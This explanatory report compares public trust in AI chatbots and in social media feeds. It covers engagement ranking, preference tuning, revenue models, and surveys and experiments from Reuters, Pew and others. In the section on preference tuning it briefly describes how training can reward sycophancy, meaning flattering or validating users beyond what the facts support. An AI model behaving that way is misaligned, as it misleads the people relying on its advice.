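# Trust in conversational AI and in social media feeds

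## What are a feed and an assistant, and what does it mean to trust one?

A social media feed is a stream of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all have one. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Companion apps use similar technology, but their makers sell them mainly as friends, partners or characters rather than tools.

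The companies behind feeds and assistants profit when people come back. Yet many people who use chatbots trust them more than they trust their feeds. How widely this holds is disputed, since some surveys of the general public find about equal trust in the two. Whether chatbots deserve the extra trust depends partly on how the two products work and who pays for them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

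Trust is the willingness to rely on a source when being wrong would do harm. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and then takes both, is trusting it. Asking it for a limerick involves hardly any trust, because a bad limerick does no harm. Frequent use is weak evidence of trust, since many people scroll through a feed every evening but would not act on what they see there.

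Trustworthiness is a property of the source, the degree to which it deserves that reliance. A user can trust an unreliable chatbot because it writes fluently, or distrust an accurate one after a single bad answer. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the source is, and it is a more sensible goal than simply increasing trust. A person who accepts a chatbot's spelling corrections but checks its drug dosages with a pharmacist probably trusts it about the right amount.

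Performance trust is the belief that a system is capable and reliable. Moral trust is the belief that it is honest and well-meaning. People need only performance trust to rely on a calculator, but they need both kinds to rely on a financial adviser, since a skilled adviser on commission can still steer a client badly. People also extend moral trust to language models, even though it is unclear whether these models have intentions at all. They do so partly through anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A user who believes that a chatbot cares may be wrong about the software, but can still reasonably ask whether the company behind it has the user's interests in mind.

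It helps to distinguish between trust in a product, in its output and in its maker. A nurse might find an assistant dependable enough to use every day, yet check all its information about drugs and think poorly of the company that sells it. If asked in a survey only about trust in "AI", the nurse could honestly answer yes or no.

Most posts in a feed are written by people and organizations other than the platform, such as a cousin, a newspaper or a stranger selling supplements. Trusting a post therefore means trusting its author, while trusting the feed means trusting how posts are selected. An assistant's reply comes from the company's own model. It may quote or link to web pages, but no other author is responsible for the wording.

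### From opening the app to seeing a post

When a user opens a feed, the platform's software first gathers candidate posts. These include recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that people with similar habits have watched or liked. For each candidate, machine-learning models estimate the chance that the user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. The software combines these estimates into a score, using weights that the platform sets, and sorts the posts by score. The platform may also apply other rules, for instance to stop one account from filling the screen, and it inserts advertisements between the posts.

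Engagement ranking does not require the user to ask for anything. It uses whatever the user does, including lingering over a post without touching it, as data for the next round of predictions.

Platforms refine the system with A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare how they behave. One common measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Makers of assistants can also run A/B tests and measure retention.

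### From question to reply

An exchange with an assistant normally starts with a prompt, the user's typed or spoken request. The software combines the prompt with the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, if the feature is on, memory (details saved from past chats). It may also add web search results. The model then uses all this text to compute how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

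Nobody writes an assistant's answers beforehand, and two people who ask the same question can get different replies. The differences come partly from chance and partly from personalization, which means the company adapts the output to what it knows or infers about a user.

People can feel more in charge with an assistant than with a feed because they choose the topic. Researchers call this feeling perceived agency, but the phrase can also mean the impression that the system has a mind and aims of its own.

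However, the contrast between asking for things and being shown them is weakening. In December 2026 OpenAI extended "dots", assistants that act without waiting for a prompt, to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

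### How an assistant learns what people like

After its first stage of training, a language model can plausibly continue almost any text, but that does not yet make it useful. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers usually begin correcting this by training it on sample conversations containing helpful replies.

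The next step is preference tuning, which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's choices, rate higher. In the classic version, the assistant writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks the best one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer a rater would pick. The assistant then writes many more answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also use ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or have another AI model judge answers against written principles.

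Preference tuning makes an assistant more accurate, as well as clearer and more polite, if the raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. But when raters cannot check a claim, or simply enjoy hearing that they are right, it can reward a confident tone or sycophancy. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or good advice support.

Preference tuning and engagement ranking both use human reactions as a target for software. A ranking system predicts what one user will do in the next few moments. In preference tuning, raters compare finished answers, usually with instructions about what counts as good, and their choices shape a model that serves everybody. Their considered judgement is a better target than a click, but the advantage shrinks if a company also tunes its model on what keeps users pressing thumbs-up or coming back.

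### Who pays

Social media feeds make most of their money from advertising. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, almost 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

Advertising income is the number of ads people see multiplied by the average price per ad. In its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 19% more ad impressions than a year earlier and a 12% higher average price per ad. Together, those increases amount to growth of about 33%, the same as the growth in the company's total revenue. More scrolling makes room for more ads at little cost to the platform, since users and outside creators supply most of the posts.

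Assistants draw on a wider mix of revenue sources. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), lists free access with advertising, subscriptions, and sales priced by usage. OpenAI shows ads only on its Free plan and on Go, one of its paid plans (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). In *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, Forlini (2026) reported in September on a $500 monthly plan at the top of the range.

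Only about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays for it, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The 100 million figure includes business subscriptions, and OpenAI has not said how many of the subscribers are individuals.

Meta plans to make money in another way from Muse, its free consumer agent, by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent funded this way earns money when the user buys something, regardless of how long they spend using it. Using one also requires a good deal of trust, since it may need access to messages, email and bank details.

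Both kinds of company gain when people return. For a feed, each visit means more ads. For an assistant, a user who returns is less likely to cancel a subscription and more likely to start one, and on the cheaper plans also sees ads. Friar writes that OpenAI's business model "lets us earn revenue as that use grows". In the company's study of people on individual plans, users sent about 50% more messages per day after six months than in their first month, and the range of tasks they had tried roughly doubled. Friar does not say whether the average includes people who had stopped using the product, which would matter a lot if the figure were read as a measure of loyalty.

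Assistant and feed companies have different incentives because their costs differ. Every chatbot reply requires a fresh run of a large model on expensive chips, and Friar counts a 20% cut in the cost of serving models among OpenAI's recent achievements. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company's adjusted losses also grew. Meta made an operating profit of $13 billion in the same quarter, even after a legal charge of almost $10 billion.

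A free user who chats all evening without seeing an ad costs the company money. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same however long they stay. Subscribers who seldom log in are the most profitable while they stay subscribed, but they tend to cancel. Subscriptions therefore give a company a reason to make its product worth keeping, but much less reason to prolong each session.

Once the ads in a conversation bring in more than the replies cost, the company earns more from a longer conversation, as a feed does from a longer visit. A company that charges by usage also earns more when customers use more, but those customers see the bill and have good reason to want the job done quickly.

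### How many people use assistants, and for what

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI said it had passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Faisal reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by early December. While its user base was growing, its market share fell below half for the first time in June, with more consumers choosing Gemini, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Meta's assistant, Meta AI, already had more than one billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*.

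Social media still has more users. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion users a day in September 2026, though that count includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which are mainly for private messages. Daily, weekly and monthly counts are also not directly comparable, because the same product has more monthly users than daily users.

The best public evidence on what people do with an assistant is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on individual plans. An automated classifier sorts one million messages a month from adults by topic and purpose. Rijo (2026) drew the figures below from these files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

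| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025, mostly because writing's share fell. The share for practical guidance rose by only two points. Looking things up now accounts for about one message in five, roughly the same as writing, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*. The share of messages from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8% over the period, and the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

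The fall in work use is a fall in share, so the number of work messages could still have grown. The data also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some of the missing work has probably moved to those products. The figures also differ from those in OpenAI's earlier study, in which non-work use was above 70% by June 2025. The new series, from a larger sample, reaches only 67.8% in September 2026.

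OpenAI also sorts messages by intent. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means wanting the assistant to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action. In 2025, 49% of messages were asking, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and the company concluded that people value the product most as an adviser. That conclusion flatters OpenAI's own product, but the later topic figures fit it reasonably well.

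Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) pointed out in February that the shift away from using ChatGPT for work also suits advertisers. Rijo found that by September, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan and 57.6% of those on Go were unrelated to work.

Users have to trust an assistant more when they ask for advice than when they ask for a draft. They can fix a clumsy email before sending it, but a person asking about a rash or a lease often lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake. Work use is also shifting toward advice and decisions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that making decisions is now the largest category of work use on ChatGPT in the United States, at 21.6% of requests, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

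## Do people trust chatbots more than social media?

Some people trust chatbots more than social media, but this varies by group and topic. In the largest international survey, the public trusts news from chatbots about as much as news on social media, while the small group who get news from chatbots trust it far more. Americans who look up health information rate chatbots as more accurate than social media. Other widely quoted figures don't answer the question because they compare chatbots with politicians or measure customer satisfaction.

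### News

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre in Oxford, runs a yearly survey of how people get news. According to the institute's *Methodology*, the polling company YouGov ran the 2026 survey online between mid-January and the end of February, with national quotas for age, gender and region. YouGov surveyed 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories, about 2,000 in each.

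The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts trust in news on social media at 22% and trust in news from chatbots at 20%, a gap too small to show that people trust either one more. Trust in news overall is 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015. Search engines also score well above both social media and chatbots.

Social media and generative AI were also nearly tied in an earlier Reuters Institute survey about political news, in which 30% of respondents trusted social media and 27% trusted generative AI. Somewhat more, 37%, trusted video networks, which matters here because much of what people now call a feed is video.

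The picture changes when the results are split by use. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, and 1% call them their main source of news. The public figure is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 4.4% + 15.3% = 19.7%

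That rounds to the published 20%. The figures for users and for the public are both right. The public figure is close to the figure for non-users because non-users are nine-tenths of the public.

The published 20% fits only if "users" means people who get news from chatbots, a much smaller and more committed group than people who use them for other things. Across six countries in 2025, 34% of people used some generative AI tool every week. If the 44% described a group of that size, the public average would be about 26%.

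### Does using a chatbot make people trust it?

The 44% and 17% fit two explanations equally well. Wary people may come to trust chatbots after trying them, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to try them. This table applies the Reuters Institute's percentages to an imaginary 1,000 people.

| Per 1,000 people | Trust chatbot news | Do not say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
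| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Do not use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

The familiar result, read across the table's rows, is that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust that news, against 17% of people who don't. The columns show that 44 of the 197 people who trust chatbot news use it (22%), compared with 56 of the 803 others (7%). People who trust chatbot news are therefore about three times as likely to use it. The table doesn't show whether the trust or the use came first.

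Comparing trust between chatbot users and non-users raises a selection problem. If people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, users will be more trusting than non-users even if using a chatbot doesn't change anyone's trust.

There is direct evidence that people select themselves in this way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 51% said they do not use chatbots. Of those non-users, 45% gave not trusting chatbots to be accurate as a major reason, and another 30% called it a minor one. This means about 23% of US adults (45% of 51%) avoid chatbots largely because they doubt the answers. Their doubts lower the trust figure for the public but are not counted in the figure for users. Distrust is only part of the explanation, since 60% of non-users gave lack of interest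 as a major reason.

Selection also affects trends in trust. Suppose another tenth of the public started to get news from chatbots, and 17% of these newcomers trusted it, the same share as among non-users today. Trust among users would fall from 44% to about 31%, even though nobody had changed their mind and trust among the public as a whole was the same. A fall in trust among users could therefore mean only that chatbots were reaching less enthusiastic people.

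Using a chatbot may build trust in some people, and a bad answer may destroy it in others, but greater use does not seem to reliably produce greater trust. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, shows that the two rose together in the United States only for a while. Chatbot use rose from 31% of adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and had dropped to 8.5 by April 2026. In Japan, use and trust rose together.

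National trends are weak evidence on this question, because news about layoffs or lawsuits can change the minds of people who have never used a chatbot. A better test would give randomly chosen people access to a chatbot, or question the same people before and after they start using one, but none of these surveys does either.

### Are chatbot users more trusting than social media users?

Comparing the 44% with the 22% for social media would be unfair because the 44% covers only chatbot users, while the 22% covers the whole public. The right comparison is with people who get news from social media, and the published totals give a rough upper limit on how many of them trust it.

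Social media and video networks supply news to 54% of people. If the 22% who trust news on social media were all among these users, about 41% of users (22 ÷ 54) would trust it, which is the maximum possible. If one in ten non-users also trusted it, the figure for users would drop to 32%. The 41% ceiling is approximate because the 54% includes people who get news only from video networks such as YouTube. Even so, people who get news from chatbots probably trust them more than people who get news from social media trust what they see there.

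Part of that lead comes from how people come to get news from each source. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, both between countries and between individuals. Its explanation is that asking a chatbot for news is still a deliberate act, whereas people often come across news on social media while doing something else. Someone who distrusts news on Facebook may see it every day because their friends are there, while someone who distrusts news from ChatGPT just doesn't ask for it. Because distrustful people stay in the social media audience but drop out of the chatbot audience, polls that compare the two sets of users make chatbots look more trusted.

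People who get news from chatbots are also more likely to be what the Reuters Institute calls "news lovers", the keenest followers of news (38%, against 22% of everyone surveyed). Their trust has limits. Those who click through from a chatbot to the original article are more likely to do so to check the story or find out about its source than people who click through from social media or search.

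Social media remains far ahead of AI as a place to get news, though use is not a measure of trust. Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare* reports a May 2026 survey of 2,062 American adults. Only 7% relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, and 57% did not rely on it at all. Social media was the most common way people had got news in the past week, at 54%.

### Health information

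Chatbots have their clearest lead over social media on health information. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports on another Pew survey, of 5,111 US adults between October 20 and 26, 2025. The researchers asked people how often they got health information from each of seven sources, then how accurate that information was. "Highly accurate" combines the answers "extremely" and "very" accurate.

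| Rating of health information by people who get it from that source | AI chatbots | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate | 18% | 7% |
| Not too accurate or not at all accurate | 23% | 47% |
| Highly accurate, according to frequent users | 45% | 24% |
| Highly accurate, according to less frequent users | 13% | 3% |

Rating a source as accurate is close to performance trust, but it does not show that people would act on the information or that they think the company behind it means well. Most chatbot users chose the middle answer, "somewhat accurate". Social media is also a low standard of comparison. Among people who get health information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% call it highly accurate, and 48% of people who use major health websites say the same about those sites.

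The same selection problem applies here, because people could rate a source only if they got information from it at least rarely. Pasquini and colleagues report that 59% of adults never get health information from chatbots and 38% never get it from social media, so the chatbot ratings come from about 40% of adults and the social media ratings from about 60%. Many chatbot sceptics may be missing from the chatbot ratings.

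As a rough test, suppose another 20% of adults started using chatbots for health information, bringing the audience up to the size of social media's, and none of them rated chatbots highly accurate. The share of users giving that rating would fall from 18% to 12%, still above social media's 7%. For chatbots to be rated inaccurate as often as social media, practically every new user would have to rate them inaccurate. The absence of sceptics from the chatbot audience probably exaggerates the gap, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

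The Pew Research Center analysis puts chatbots ahead of social media among frequent and less frequent users alike, and frequent users make up about 18% of the people rating each source. Keener users therefore don't explain the gap either, at least if frequency of use is a fair measure of keenness. Among people who at least sometimes get health information from chatbots, 61% also get it from social media, so many of them can compare the two.

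A single rating for "social media" has to cover many different authors, so a user can give a low rating overall and still trust one doctor's videos completely. A chatbot's answers also vary in quality, but they all come in the same voice, which makes a single rating easier to give.

### The claim that people trust chatbots more than politicians

*How the World Lives with AI*, a report from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, covers seven rounds of research in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 55% trust AI chatbots, about 34% trust AI companies, and 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.

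Participants rated the two separately, although the previous sentence suggests that they chose between them. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in one round of about 1,050 people, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to. The share who trusted their chatbot but not their representatives could therefore be anything from 30% to 58%, depending on how many people trusted both. When the researchers asked directly whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their representatives, 37% agreed.

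The figure for trust in chatbots also depends on the round. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three rounds from March to August 2025 and reports 50%.

The 21-point gap in trust between chatbots and their makers is more relevant to feeds, since it suggests that people can like a product while doubting the company that sells it. But some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* asked whether chatbots would act in people's "best interests" and whether AI companies would "do what is right". A person could reasonably expect a chatbot to serve their own interests and also think its maker treats artists or the environment badly.

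The sample is a bigger concern. According to Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, Prolific, an online platform that supplies paid research volunteers, recruited about 1,000 people for each round. Prolific set quotas so that each region's share of the sample matched its share of the world's population. It also balanced the sample by sex and country where it had plenty of volunteers, but took anyone in the region, first come, first served, where volunteers were scarce. Participants then spent about half an hour on an online discussion platform.

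The Collective Intelligence Project calls this a representative sample of the globe. It has the right number of participants from regions such as Southeast Asia, but they all have internet access and have signed up to do online studies. Such people may be unusually comfortable with AI.

People in the United States trust chatbots more than social media. In late 2024, researchers put the same questions from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from a nationally representative sample. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that 64% of the Prolific group had talked with an AI or a robot, compared with 29% of the representative group. The Prolific group also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers adjusted for age, income and other differences.

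The Reuters Institute's figures can illustrate the possible effect of recruitment. If 44% of users and 17% of everyone else trust chatbots, trust would be 34% in a sample where 64% are users and 25% in one where 29% are, a nine-point difference from recruitment alone. This is only an illustration, because the American comparison did not measure trust in chatbots and Prolific's volunteers in Kenya or Indonesia may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Even so, the possible effect of recruitment makes the 55% a poor estimate of what the world's public thinks.

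The project's trust figures cover politicians, companies, faith leaders and doctors but not social media, so even a perfect sample would not show whether people trust chatbots more than feeds. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) nevertheless includes social media in its headline. The article's closest evidence is the project's finding about how AI and social media affect people's certainty in their beliefs, which is a different subject from trust.

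CleanTechnica also reports a newer result from the project that shows limits to this trust. Almost 40% of respondents said an AI system would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% said a person would. Yet only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the decision. If trust is defined as willingness to rely on a source, the 3.7% is arguably the better measure of it.

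### Companies and brands

Chatbots' advantage over social media nearly disappears when Americans judge the companies. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand to "do the right thing", which is much closer to moral trust than to a view about accuracy. It then calculates the share of people who distrust the brand among those who have heard of it. Laughlin reports average distrust of 25.5% for AI brands and 25.4% for social media brands. AI has the tenth-highest distrust of the 198 industries compared, with social media just behind it.

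High distrust can coexist with a fair amount of trust. For the average leading AI brand, 25% of American adults express some or a lot of trust, 17% express little or none, and 58% have no opinion. These averages could shift quickly once the undecided form opinions.

Meta AI comes from a company known mainly for its social media feeds. 38% of adults trust it, the same share as trust Google's Gemini, but 30% distrust it, compared with 15% for Gemini. Laughlin notes that even people who do not use AI tend to have an opinion of Meta AI, and attributes this to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. Their opinion of the assistant may partly reflect what they think of Meta's feeds.

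AI companies do better on a narrower question. In a survey of 1,048 US adults on May 6, 2026, Morning Consult asked which institutions people trusted to use AI responsibly. Distrust outweighed trust by 14 points for AI companies and by 23 points for social media platforms. AI companies therefore had a nine-point lead, but the question was about the one activity in which they specialize.

Gottfried and colleagues at Pew also found that 59% of Americans have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 8% have a great deal or quite a bit. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%, and that fewer now trust businesses to use it responsibly.

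These results do not contradict the ones on health, since people can rely on a product and still distrust its maker. Chatbots score higher than social media in surveys about accuracy, but the gap is smaller in surveys about the companies behind them.

### A satisfaction score mistaken for trust

In April 2026 the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) published scores for six AI platforms, based on a survey of 2,711 US adults. The results appeared to put social media ahead of AI. Pendlebury, reporting them, listed scores of 73 for AI, 78 for YouTube and 77 for TikTok, and called Gemini the "most trusted AI platform".

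The original release, ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), shows that the 73 is AI's customer satisfaction score on a scale from 0 to 100, not a percentage or a measure of trust. The 78 is YouTube's score alone. The social media industry as a whole scored 74, which is why ACSI describes it as on par with AI.

People can easily be satisfied with an app they don't trust. Someone may enjoy using an app on a dull train journey without believing anything they read on it. Selection also affects these satisfaction scores. Premium subscribers gave ChatGPT 80 and Gemini 82, well above the overall scores of 73 and 76. Better features may have pleased them, but people who already liked the product were also more likely to pay for it.

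### For whom, where and for which tasks

The claim that people trust chatbots more than social media holds best for Americans who use them to look up health information. The tenth of people worldwide who get news from chatbots probably also trust them more than people who get news from social media trust social media. The claim does not hold for news among the general public, and in the United States it holds only weakly, if at all, for trust in the companies behind them.

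People who use chatbots heavily do not necessarily trust them. Young adults are among the most likely to use chatbots, yet Generation Z has the lowest net trust in leading AI brands of any American age group in Morning Consult's data, at 4.1 points compared with 17.7 for millennials. Laughlin adds that Generation Z trusts most consumer brands less than older people do, so its low opinion of chatbots does not show that it prefers social media feeds. Income makes a larger difference than age, with net trust in AI brands at 23.7 points among people earning at least $100,000 a year and 7.8 among those earning less than $50,000.

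Trust in ChatGPT varies widely by country. Its net trust is 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil, but 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain, 6.7 in Australia and 3.0 in Canada. Those four English-speaking countries average about 10, against about 41 for the other 24 that Morning Consult tracks. Net trust is also low in Sweden and the Netherlands, at about 10 each, and in Russia, at 12.7, so Laughlin slightly oversimplifies in treating distrust as mainly a problem of rich English-speaking countries. Britain also has the lowest trust in news from chatbots in the Reuters Institute survey, at 6%.

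Trust in ChatGPT is high in Brazil and India, but people there may trust their feeds just as much. The Reuters Institute found that people use chatbots for news more in countries where they also rely heavily on search engines, social media and video platforms. To compare trust in chatbots and feeds country by country, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions about both.

There is also little evidence about much of what people do with assistants. For example, none of these surveys compares chatbots with social media as a source of tutoring or how-to advice.

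## Why did people lose trust in social media feeds?

Critics usually blame engagement ranking for low trust in social media. They argue that platforms favour posts that people react to, so feeds fill up with posts that anger or mislead, and people stop trusting them. There is fairly good experimental evidence that ranking promotes such posts, at least on Twitter (now X). The claim that this made people lose trust is mostly an inference, and trust in news on social media was already low before the best-known scandals.

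### How a formula can favour an angry post

An engagement-ranking system gives every candidate post a score. In simplified form:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The Σ means the software adds up the results for all the actions the platform counts. In April 2023, Twitter's system used ten predictions, including whether the user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

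Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. These weights and the two posts in the table are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.01 | (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25 |
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.04 | (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65 |

The angry post scores more than twice as high, although the user is only half as likely to like it. A comment adds the same amount to the score whether it praises the post or objects to it. The user may well prefer not to see the angry post, but the formula doesn't include that preference.

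The angry post would still come first with a smaller weight, as long as a comment counts for more than about 1.7 likes (0.05 ÷ 0.03).

Platforms have decent reasons to value comments highly. Writing one takes more effort than tapping a button, and many people joined social media to talk to friends. But people also make an effort to argue with strangers, and those arguments count the same as conversations with friends in a simple tally of comments.

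### What people click and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences. Milli and colleagues tested how well it matched users' stated preferences.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The newest tweets reflect whom a person has chosen to follow, so comparing them with the ranked tweets helps separate the effect of ranking from the user's own taste for angry accounts.

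Ranked tweets expressed more anger than tweets in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger were normally distributed, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about that side.

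Ranked tweets made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their systems for retention and that people should come back to things that make them feel good.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, they rated ranked tweets slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological political tweets. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, even though it showed them political tweets they said they wanted less.

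Ranking a feed by what users say they want to see also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets in each person's feed by stated preference, anger and partisan hostility fell, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study captured the timelines at only one point in time. It also covered only Twitter, whose formula has probably changed since.

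News has a similar gap between what draws a reaction and what is worth reading. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than ten million posts on seven platforms, including X, LinkedIn, Bluesky and Truth Social. A user's links to lower-quality news sites drew more engagement than the same user's links to better ones, even on left-leaning platforms. Because the comparison was between posts by the same user, the result does not simply reflect popular people sharing unreliable sites.

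A system that ranks by predicted engagement would tend to push links to poor-quality news up. But readers may react more to such news even without ranking. Mastodon, one of the seven platforms, shows posts in chronological order by default. Engagement is also ambiguous, since some people comment on a false story to correct it.

### Can a feed change political attitudes?

Feelings about a single tweet may fade within minutes, so other researchers have changed people's real feeds for days or weeks to look for longer-lasting effects.

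In the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension they had built to re-sort X's "For You" feed while people were using it (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Before the intervention, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint; *Science* published the study in 2025.

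The 1,256 participants each joined one of two trials, each with a control group. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for a week, and people's feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In the other, the extension added flagged posts, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

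Participants also reported less anger while scrolling when they saw fewer flagged posts, and more anger when they saw extra ones. These differences had disappeared by the final survey.

Some results complicate the example of the angry post. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts attracted more engagement than non-political ones, but flagged posts did not attract more than moderate political posts. Moving flagged posts lower in the feed had no detectable effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Perhaps X could show people much less hostility without losing much engagement. But a trial of this size could have missed a small loss of attention, which would still matter to a company that sells advertising.

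This experiment tested the effect of a type of post, using a ranking the researchers had designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own ranking in 2023 by randomly assigning nearly 5,000 active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

Gauthier and colleagues report that people who switched from X's chronological feed to its ranked one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties or which party people identified with.

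The researchers attribute this to a change in whom people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to a chronological feed.

The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Turning off Facebook's ranking had no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right*. Milli and colleagues add that the switch had no significant effect on hostility between parties on either platform, even though the researchers measured attitudes up to three months after the experiment began.

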